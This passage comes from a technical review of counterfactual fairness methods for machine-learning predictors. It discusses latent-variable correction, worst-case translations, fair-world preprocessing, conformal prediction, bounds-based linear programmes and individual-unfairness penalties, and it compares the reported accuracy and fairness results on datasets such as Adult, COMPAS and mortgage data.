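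One kind of mistake in the additive model is visible in the data. If the two men had scored 50 and 90 instead of 60 and 80, the model would still translate the women's 50 and 70 into 60 and 80, scores that no man has. Keeping ranks would give 50 and 90. It is harder to notice when the equations leave out an interaction between sex and background. The error terms then absorb the interaction, and the "corrected" features still partly depend on sex.

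Chiappa and Gillam therefore add a latent variable for each feature that needs correcting. A neural network infers the latent variable's likely values from the person's record. For a new person, the program draws hundreds of these values, generates a corrected feature from each, and averages the resulting predictions. A penalty during training pushes the latent variable towards the same distribution for men and women.

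They first tested this on the Berkeley admissions data, which they had altered so that the university discriminated against women. A predictor that used sex and department was 71.6% accurate, and one that used only department was 67.9% accurate. The corrected predictor reached 67.1%, so it lost little of the fair information. For the Adult census data, they corrected the direct effect of sex and the effects through marital status:

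| Training steps | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected | Difference between the sexes in the latent variable for marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 81.7% | 611 |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% | 6.7 |
| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% | 3.2 |

The penalty began only after 5,000 steps, so the 81.7% accuracy came from a predictor whose latent variable still differed greatly between men and women. The results at 8,000 and 15,000 steps are better to compare with the 72% that Nabi and Shpitser achieved by averaging out. By 20,000 steps, the corrected predictor was no better than one that ignores all the features.

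As in the start-up example, reversing the ranks can leave the latent variable's distribution unchanged, so the penalty does not rule out a reversal. When a hidden confounder makes an effect unidentifiable, models with different effects can fit the data equally well, and maximising the fit does not determine which is correct. This is a problem for Chiappa and Gillam's further suggestion that a latent-variable model could learn such an effect. Ma and colleagues similarly object that later neural methods do not guarantee that they infer the correct latent variable.

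### Guarding against the worst translation

Ma and colleagues train ten neural networks to generate each person's features under the other value of the sensitive attribute. They then penalise the predictor for the largest average change in predictions that any of the ten networks produces. Nothing ensures that the ten include both the rank-keeping and the rank-reversing translation. For a single continuous feature, an analyst could calculate both translations directly.

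As with Russell and colleagues' competing causal models, full protection against both would have a serious drawback, because all four people in the test example would get the same score.

Ma and colleagues also leave the sensitive attribute out of the predictor, arguing that including it could only make predictions less fair. But if a woman's 50 corresponds to a man's 60, a fair predictor has to take into account whether a 60 belongs to a woman or a man. Kusner and colleagues' insurer needed to know drivers' race for the same reason.

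On the COMPAS data, the method predicted reoffending with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for the official score. It reduced the false positive rate for Black defendants from 42.0% to 35.2%, while the false negative rate rose from 26.9% to 30.3%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fairness penalty, because the official score comes from a different model.

### Do the trade-offs disappear in a fair world?

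In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue that the conflict between fairness and accuracy comes from measuring accuracy on biased data. They imagine a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which the sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome. They translate real data into this world using Plečko and Meinshausen's method and residual-based warping, which also keeps people's ranks but estimates them from a prediction model's errors.

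They simulated 25 pairs of datasets about credit applicants, each with one dataset from a real world with discrimination and one from the fair world. They trained predictors on the real data with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average predictions, and gradually increased the penalty. As the predictors became fairer, they became less accurate on real test data but more accurate on data from the fair world and on both kinds of translated data.

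The second dataset contained 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. For the next table, Leininger and colleagues trained and tested unconstrained predictors within each world. A parity score of 1 means both groups receive favourable predictions equally often.

| Data | Parity, simulation | AUC, simulation | Parity, mortgages | AUC, mortgages |
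|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.809 | 0.716 |
| True fair world | 0.987 | 0.897 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Plečko and Meinshausen's method | 0.982 | 0.886 | 0.989 | 0.712 |
| Residual-based warping | 0.982 | 0.893 | 0.994 | 0.713 |

The groups' error rates also became nearly equal, as did the share of favourable predictions that were correct. With an imperfect predictor, all of this is normally possible only if the outcome is equally common in both groups, as it is in the fair world by construction.

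The result assumes that the entire effect of race is unjust, as Leininger and colleagues acknowledge, and that the causal graph is known. It also depends on translating the outcomes used to measure accuracy. A translation has to turn about 38% of Black applicants' rejections into approvals to bring their approval rate up to the white rate. An AUC of 0.71 on these data measures how well a predictor matches the translated decisions, but nobody knows whether the translation chose the right applicants to approve.

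The measures in the table could not detect a mistake of this kind, because any translation that gave Black applicants the white applicants' joint distribution of features and outcomes would score equally well on them, including one that reversed everybody's rank. If the outcome is repayment, as in the simulation, the lender still faces the real-world losses described earlier.

### Combining two predictions for one person

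Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, start with the most accurate predictor, whether or not it is fair. They apply it to a person's actual features and to the features the person would have had with the other value of the sensitive attribute. The fair prediction is the average of these two predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population.

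They assume that the sensitive attribute is independent of a latent variable U, and that within each group U and the features determine each other exactly. If the counterfactual features are also correct, no counterfactually fair predictor is more accurate, whether one measures squared error or cross-entropy. For squared error, the unavoidable increase is

P(A = 1) × P(A = 0) × average over U of (E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²

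The assumption means that each person has exactly one counterfactual, but it does not determine which one. The next table shows the method applied to the four test-takers under both translations.

| | Woman with 50 | Woman with 70 | Man with 60 | Man with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained prediction | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fair prediction if ranks stay the same | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
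| Fair prediction if ranks reverse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Making the predictions fair raises the mean squared error by 0.01 if ranks stay the same and by 0.02 if they reverse. Zhou and colleagues call this increase the inherent trade-off between fairness and performance, but in this example the data do not determine its size.

They also limit the error caused by wrong counterfactuals. If the predictor changes by at most L for each unit of a feature, and the estimated counterfactual is off by at most ε, then the average change in a person's prediction is at most L × ε. Here the predictor changes by 0.01 per point. If the analyst assumes that ranks are kept but they actually reverse, every counterfactual is off by 20 points, so the limit is 0.2. The woman with 50 gets 0.4 and would have got 0.6 as a man, a change equal to the limit. The limit is reassuring only if the analyst has some reason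 to think ε is small.

### Fair ranges instead of single predictions

Conformal prediction is a standard way to make a predictor report a set of likely outcomes rather than one. The analyst measures how far the predictor's past predictions were from the truth, finds the distance that covers, say, 90% of cases, and includes every outcome within that distance of a new prediction. Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, adapt the method so that a person's set does not depend on the sensitive attribute.

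They average each possible outcome's distances from the factual and counterfactual predictions. Suppose a model predicts a grade of 3.0 for a student as a woman and 3.4 for the same student as a man, and the cut-off for the average distance is 0.5. Her set runs from 2.7 to 3.7, and she would have the same set as a man. The proof uses the same assumption as Zhou and colleagues' proof, and the counterfactuals must again be correct.

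On data about law students' first-year grades, with race as the sensitive attribute, the results were:

| Method | Outcomes covered | Average width | Disparity between factual and counterfactual sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 89.8% | 2.85 | 0.405 |
| Factual and counterfactual sets merged | 94.4% | 3.57 | 0 |
| Averaged distances | 90.0% | 3.11 | 0 |
| Zhou and colleagues' predictor, then ordinary conformal prediction | 89.7% | 2.96 | 0 |

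A disparity of 0 means the sets are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. Averaging the distances leaves the original predictor unchanged, but starting from Zhou and colleagues' fair predictor gave narrower sets.

The disparities of 0 assume that a causal model fitted to the data gives the true counterfactuals. When Guldogan and colleagues added random noise to the counterfactuals, the disparity for averaged distances rose to 0.03 for the law students and to between 0.11 and 0.26 in three other datasets. They did not test systematic mistakes such as reversed ranks. Coverage is safer because it holds even with the wrong counterfactuals, as long as the same scoring rule is used for past and new cases.

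### Parity at each level of ability

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses a counterfactual that keeps a student's ability v but redraws all the other influences on the coursework, such as a distracting neighbour. It therefore doesn't require knowing what that particular student's coursework would have been. Counterfactual fairness then means demographic parity within each level of v, meaning that predictions for students of equal ability must have the same distribution in every group.

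This makes the definition easier to check, but weaker for the individual. A student with bad luck in one world may have good luck in the other, so the two predictions for that student may differ. The analyst must also be able to work out v from a student's features and group, and v must be independent of the sensitive attribute.

If v is recorded, it can reveal that high values of a feature in one group correspond to low values in the other. This was the case in an artificial dataset where v raised a feature in one group and lowered it in the other. A method that enforced only overall demographic parity matched high values with high ones and left a quarter of the original unfairness among people with the same v. The new method removed almost all of that unfairness, which it could do only because v was recorded.

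In an experiment with data on Black and white law students, the result depended largely on which of two estimates of ability (v) was used. With the estimate from a causal model like Kusner and colleagues', the method reduced the difference between the groups at equal ability to 0.9% of its original size, and the overall difference to 0.15%. The prediction error rose by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% for predicting from v alone.

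With a neural network's estimates of ability, the difference at equal ability fell only to 20% and the overall difference to 77%, while the error rose by 0.2%. This is probably partly because the estimates still differ between Black and white students, so the method treats much of the gap in their predicted grades as a difference in ability.

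## Can a predictor be made fair when only bounds are known?

An analyst who knows only the bounds on an unfair effect can still build a fair predictor by keeping both bounds within the tolerance. The effect is then small enough in every causal model that fits the data and the graph.

This works because the analyst chooses the predictor. Nobody can change past decisions, so the data determine how wide the bounds on discrimination in them are. The bounds for a predictor depend on how it uses people's features, so choosing a different predictor can narrow them. As Chikahara notes, we know the function that turns people's features into a prediction, even though we don't know the functions that generate those features.

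### Fair, unfair or undetermined

Bounds allow three verdicts. An effect is fair if its whole interval lies within the tolerance, unfair if the whole interval lies outside it on one side, and otherwise undetermined. Wu and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.1 in either direction, and their artificial data with independent hidden variables contain a case of each:

| Interval | True effect | Verdict |
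|---|---|---|
| −0.078 to −0.021 | −0.056 | Fair |
| 0.128 to 0.285 | 0.232 | Unfair |
| 0.088 to 0.505 | 0.344 | Undetermined |
| 0.011 to 0.150 | 0.080 | Undetermined |

The effect in the third row is more than three times the tolerance and the effect in the last row is within it, but an auditor who sees only the intervals has to call both "undetermined". A designer can treat that verdict as a failure and keep changing the predictor until the verdict is "fair". This rule is safe, but it also rejects some fair predictors, such as the one in the last row.

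### Correcting a trained classifier

Wu, Zhang and Wu apply this rule to a classifier that someone has already trained. They leave the classifier alone and replace its decisions with new ones, which may be partly random. The optimisation problem has these parts:

- **Variables.** For each combination of features, sensitive attribute and original decision, the unknown is the probability that the new decision is favourable.
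- **Constraints.** For every profile, the upper bound on the effect of switching A must be at most τ, and the lower bound at least −τ. The bounds are the closed-form ones, which use the highest and lowest predictions over the possible values of the mediators in the profile.
- **Loss.** The aim is to minimise the share of people whose new decision differs from the recorded outcome.

All of this can be written in linear form in the unknown probabilities. If 30% of people with certain features succeeded, accepting them with probability q gives an expected error rate of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is linear in q. The maximum in the upper bound is not linear, but keeping the largest of several numbers below a limit is the same as keeping each of them below it. Where a bound averages several maxima, adding one variable for each maximum makes the constraints linear. A standard solver can therefore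 find the best solution, whereas constrained maximum likelihood risks stopping at a poor one.

### Accuracy and fairness compared

Wu, Zhang and Wu compared their method with two of Kusner and colleagues' workarounds, one that uses only variables A does not affect (its non-descendants) and one that assumes additive errors. They applied each method to logistic regression and to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that can fit more complicated patterns. The table shows accuracy on test data, with τ = 0.05.

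| Method | Synthetic, logistic | Synthetic, SVM | Adult, logistic | Adult, SVM | Met the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 60.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 77.4% | No |
| Non-descendants only | 56.6% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 66.9% | Yes |
| Additive errors | 59.7% | 62.5% | 73.9% | 77.2% | No |
| Bounds | 62.5% | 62.5% | 69.5% | 69.4% | Yes |

The synthetic data came from a known causal model, so the true effects are available. The unconstrained logistic regression had an effect of 1.000 for two of the four profiles, meaning it rejected everyone with those profiles but would have accepted them under the other value of A. The additive version had effects of −0.233 and 1.000 for two profiles. The corrected classifier's largest effect was 0.049, just within the tolerance.

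Only bounds on the unfair effect are available for the Adult census data. The unconstrained logistic regression was certainly unfair to two of the four reported profiles, with lower bounds of 0.304 and 0.398. The additive version was certainly unfair to the other two, with both bounds at −1.000. The corrected classifier's bounds were all between −0.047 and 0.050.

On the synthetic data, the fairness constraint surprisingly raised accuracy from 60.4% to 62.5%. Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it misses patterns in which a feature raises the probability of the outcome for some people and lowers it for others. The corrected classifier can capture these patterns because it sets a separate probability for every combination of features. The gain did not come from reduced overfitting, since the corrected classifier was also more accurate on the training data,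 by 62.0% to 60.1%.

If the original classifier always gives the same decision to people with the same features and attribute, the correction can replace that decision with any other, so the solution should be the same whichever such classifier it starts from. This explains why the two figures for bounds on each dataset are nearly identical. The support vector machine is a better baseline for measuring how much accuracy the fairness constraints remove. Its training accuracy was 65.7%, and the correction without its fairness constraints would do at least as well, so the constraints reduce accuracy by at least 3.7 percentage points.

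The 70.4% accuracy reported for the Adult dataset is harder to accept. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports about three people with low incomes for every one with a high income, so a predictor that assigns everyone a low income would be right 75.2% of the time. That predictor meets every constraint because sex has no effect on it, so the best solution to the linear programme should be at least as accurate on the training data. Wu, Zhang and Wu may have used a version of the data with a different share of high incomes, or measured accuracy in some other way. They also report 65,123 records, while the survey gives 48,842. The difference is exactly the size of the dataset's official test file, so they probably counted that file twice, but this would barely change the share of high incomes.

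### The pull towards constant predictions

The constraints become very restrictive when a person's profile includes every mediator that the predictor uses. A woman with a given background might have had any mediator value as a man, so her score must be within the tolerance τ of the score of every man with that background. The scores of two such men can then differ by at most 2τ, however different their qualifications. If τ is zero, everyone with the same background gets the same score, and the method reduces to using only variables that A does not affect.

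The same happens at any tolerance below 1 if decisions are not random, because each decision is then either 0 or 1, and two different decisions differ by 1. Any gain over the simpler workaround in this case therefore comes from randomizing decisions. On the synthetic data, one mediator was not part of the profile, so the predictor could use it more freely, which probably explains some of the six-point gain there.

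The original hiring table shows how little a lottery can help. Half the applicants are women, and the analyst wants to predict the firm's past offers with a tolerance of 0.05. The best corrected predictor accepts men with certificates 5% of the time and rejects everyone else.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best unconstrained | 66.0% |
| Best fair predictor if the causal model is known | 60.9% |
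| Best fair predictor under the bounds | 60.3% |
| Reject everyone | 60.0% |

The second row assumes that every woman with a certificate would also have held one as a man. A third of the women without one would then have gained one as men. The analyst can now accept men with certificates 15% of the time, as long as women with certificates have a similar chance. Knowing the model adds only 0.6 percentage points. Most of the loss in this example comes from counterfactual fairness itself, which treats the whole effect of sex through the certificate as unfair, rather than from not knowing the model.

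### Penalising the chance of individual unfairness

Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, define the probability of individual unfairness as the share of people whose decision would change if the sensitive attribute A switched only along the unfair paths. If this share is zero, the predictor treats every individual fairly along those paths.

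Like Yan and colleagues' measure of direct harm, this share is not identified, but it has an upper bound. Let α be the acceptance rate if everyone had A = 0, and β the rate if A then switched to 1 along the unfair paths. The bound is

P(decision changes) ≤ 2 × [ β(1 − α) + α(1 − β) ]

The expression in square brackets is the share of people whose decision would change if the two outcomes were independent. Doubling it gives an upper bound even if they are not. If α + β is at most 1, the share of people whose decision changes is largest when nobody is accepted in both cases, and that share is α + β. The bound equals 2(α + β) − 4αβ, which is at least α + β because α + β ≥ (α + β)² ≥ 4αβ. The case where α + β exceeds 1 is symmetrical.

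The training procedure estimates α and β as weighted averages of the classifier's predictions, then adds the expression in brackets, multiplied by a chosen weight λ, to the prediction error. Because it needs only these two rates, it doesn't require additive errors or any other assumption about the form of the equations. The rates must be identified, however, so the procedure can't be used when there is a recanting witness.

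In artificial data from a known model, Chikahara and colleagues could compute the true probability of individual unfairness. It was 5.0% for the classifier trained with the bound and 2.6% for one trained with the true probability as the penalty, so relying on the bound raised it by only 2.4 percentage points in this experiment.

The penalty favors predictors for which α and β are both close to 0 or both close to 1, because the bound is small only then. In the hiring table, where α = 0.32 and β = 0.42, the bound is 0.94. Making the firm's decisions fair on average, with α = β = 0.42, would raise it to 0.97. Chikahara and colleagues present this property of the bound as the reason their method guarantees fairness for individuals. They are right, because if a predictor would reject almost everyone in both cases, few people's decisions can differ between them. Decisions can still vary through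 features that the analyst counts as fair, such as strength in a physically demanding job, but only to the extent that these features differ from the values people would have had with A = 0.

The penalty also applies to predictors that are already fair. Suppose a firm accepts all older applicants and no younger ones, and the two groups are equally large. Sex doesn't affect age, so changing an applicant's sex would not change the decision. But α and β are both 0.5, so the bound is 1. Computing the penalty separately within each age group would remove it, since both rates would be 1 among older applicants and 0 among younger ones.

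The results on real data suggest that the pull towards a constant is strong:

| Method | German Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 81.0% | 83.2% |
| Limit on the average unfair effect (Nabi and Shpitser) | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| Corrected features (Chiappa and Gillam) | 76.0% | 73.4% |
| Features on unfair paths removed | 73.0% | 74.7% |
| Penalty on the bound | 75.0% | 75.2% |

The last figure for Adult, 75.2%, is the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone. Chikahara and colleagues got the same figure when they replaced the neural network with a logistic regression. The classifier probably assigned a low income to nearly everybody. They describe the method as fairer "at a slight cost of accuracy", but on Adult accuracy fell by 8 percentage points, which seems to be everything the features could contribute. The German Credit test set has only 100 people, so the differences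 in that column could easily be due to chance.

When hidden confounders make α and β unidentifiable, the method replaces each rate in the penalty with its upper or lower bound, whichever makes the penalty larger. In the hiring table without the cross-world assumption, β could be anything from 0 to 0.7, and the limit on the share of people affected rises from 0.94 to 1.59, which rules nothing out because a share can't exceed 1. Training therefore has to push the rates even closer to 0 or 1. On artificial data with a hidden confounder, the extended method was 95.7% accurate, compared with 97.2% for an unconstrained classifier. But the published equations imply that about 96% of the applicants in these data get the job, so accepting everyone would have been about as accurate as the extended method.

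### The min-max problem

Wu and colleagues ended PC-Fairness with a plan for training predictors under the tightest possible bounds. An inner optimisation would search the causal models that fit the data for the one with the largest unfair effect, and an outer one would choose the predictor:

min over predictors f of { error(f) + λ × max over models k of effect(f, k) }

A full version also needs an inner search for the most negative effect, which the plan does not mention. The problem was left for future work. It is hard because the effect involves products of the predictor's probabilities and the causal model's, and both are now unknown. The problem is linear in either set when the other is fixed, but not in both together.

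In the hiring example, this difficulty disappears. For women without a certificate, the only unknown is the share who would have held one as men, which is between a third and 1. The effect is a straight-line function of that share, so the worst case is always at one end of the range. The analyst can impose the limit at both ends and ignore everything in between. (Here this gives the same predictor as the closed-form bounds.)

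With more variables there are too many extreme cases to list. Linear-programming duality avoids listing them by turning the inner maximisation into a minimisation over additional variables. This minimisation can then be merged with the outer problem into a single linear programme. The method requires the set of causal models to have a linear description, so the analyst has to allow arbitrary confounding among the features. The programme also needs a constraint for every combination of the features' response functions. The predictor's own response is known, so it adds no combinations, but even five binary features give too many to handle.

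Later methods with a worst-case step have mostly searched a smaller set than all the causal models that fit the data, or a different one. Schröder and colleagues limit the strength of the hidden confounding, Chikahara considers a list of possible adjustment sets, and Ma and colleagues use ten neural networks. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (Duong, Li and Xu, 2023) proposes a minimax game for cases where the causal model is unknown or wrong and proves an error bound for it, but the game does not search over the causal models that fit the data.

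The Bayesian sampler in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* draws models that fit the data, but using it for training would require rerunning it each time the predictor changed.

### A fair prediction and a fair outcome

The guarantee for a predictor is in one respect stronger than the bounds on past decisions suggest. When a hidden confounder was behind all the variables, the intervals in PC-Fairness had width 1 because the confounder could directly affect the decision. It cannot directly affect the score of a predictor that uses only recorded features. If every man's score is within 0.05 of every woman's among people with the same background, then a woman's score would have changed by at most 0.05 had she been a man, whatever features she would then have had and whatever hidden causes link those features.

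This also holds for applicants from the unfair distribution. The limit applies to each pair of scores, so it does not rely on differences cancelling out in a particular population, as a limit on an average effect does. The analyst must still know which variables A affects. If a variable treated as background is really a mediator, the comparison leaves out some of the people whose scores matter.

But the guarantee covers only the score. It does not show whether the recorded decisions were discriminatory, and it does not limit the effect of A on what happens to people afterwards. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) points out that people adapt their behaviour to a predictor, so a counterfactually fair prediction may still lead to an unfair future. Suppose a bank gives a woman the same score she would have received as a man, and rejects her. Rejected applicants can take a course that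 improves their finances, but the course accepts mostly men. A year later she is worse off than she would have been as a man, although the score was fair.

The paper proposes that a person's future status, rather than the prediction, should be unaffected by the sensitive attribute. It derives conditions under which a predictor can achieve this and gives an algorithm for training one. Such a predictor may have to give the woman a better score than she would have received as a man, to make up for the course. Deciding how much better her score should be requires a model of how people respond to their scores, and the bank doesn't control that response the way it controls the score.
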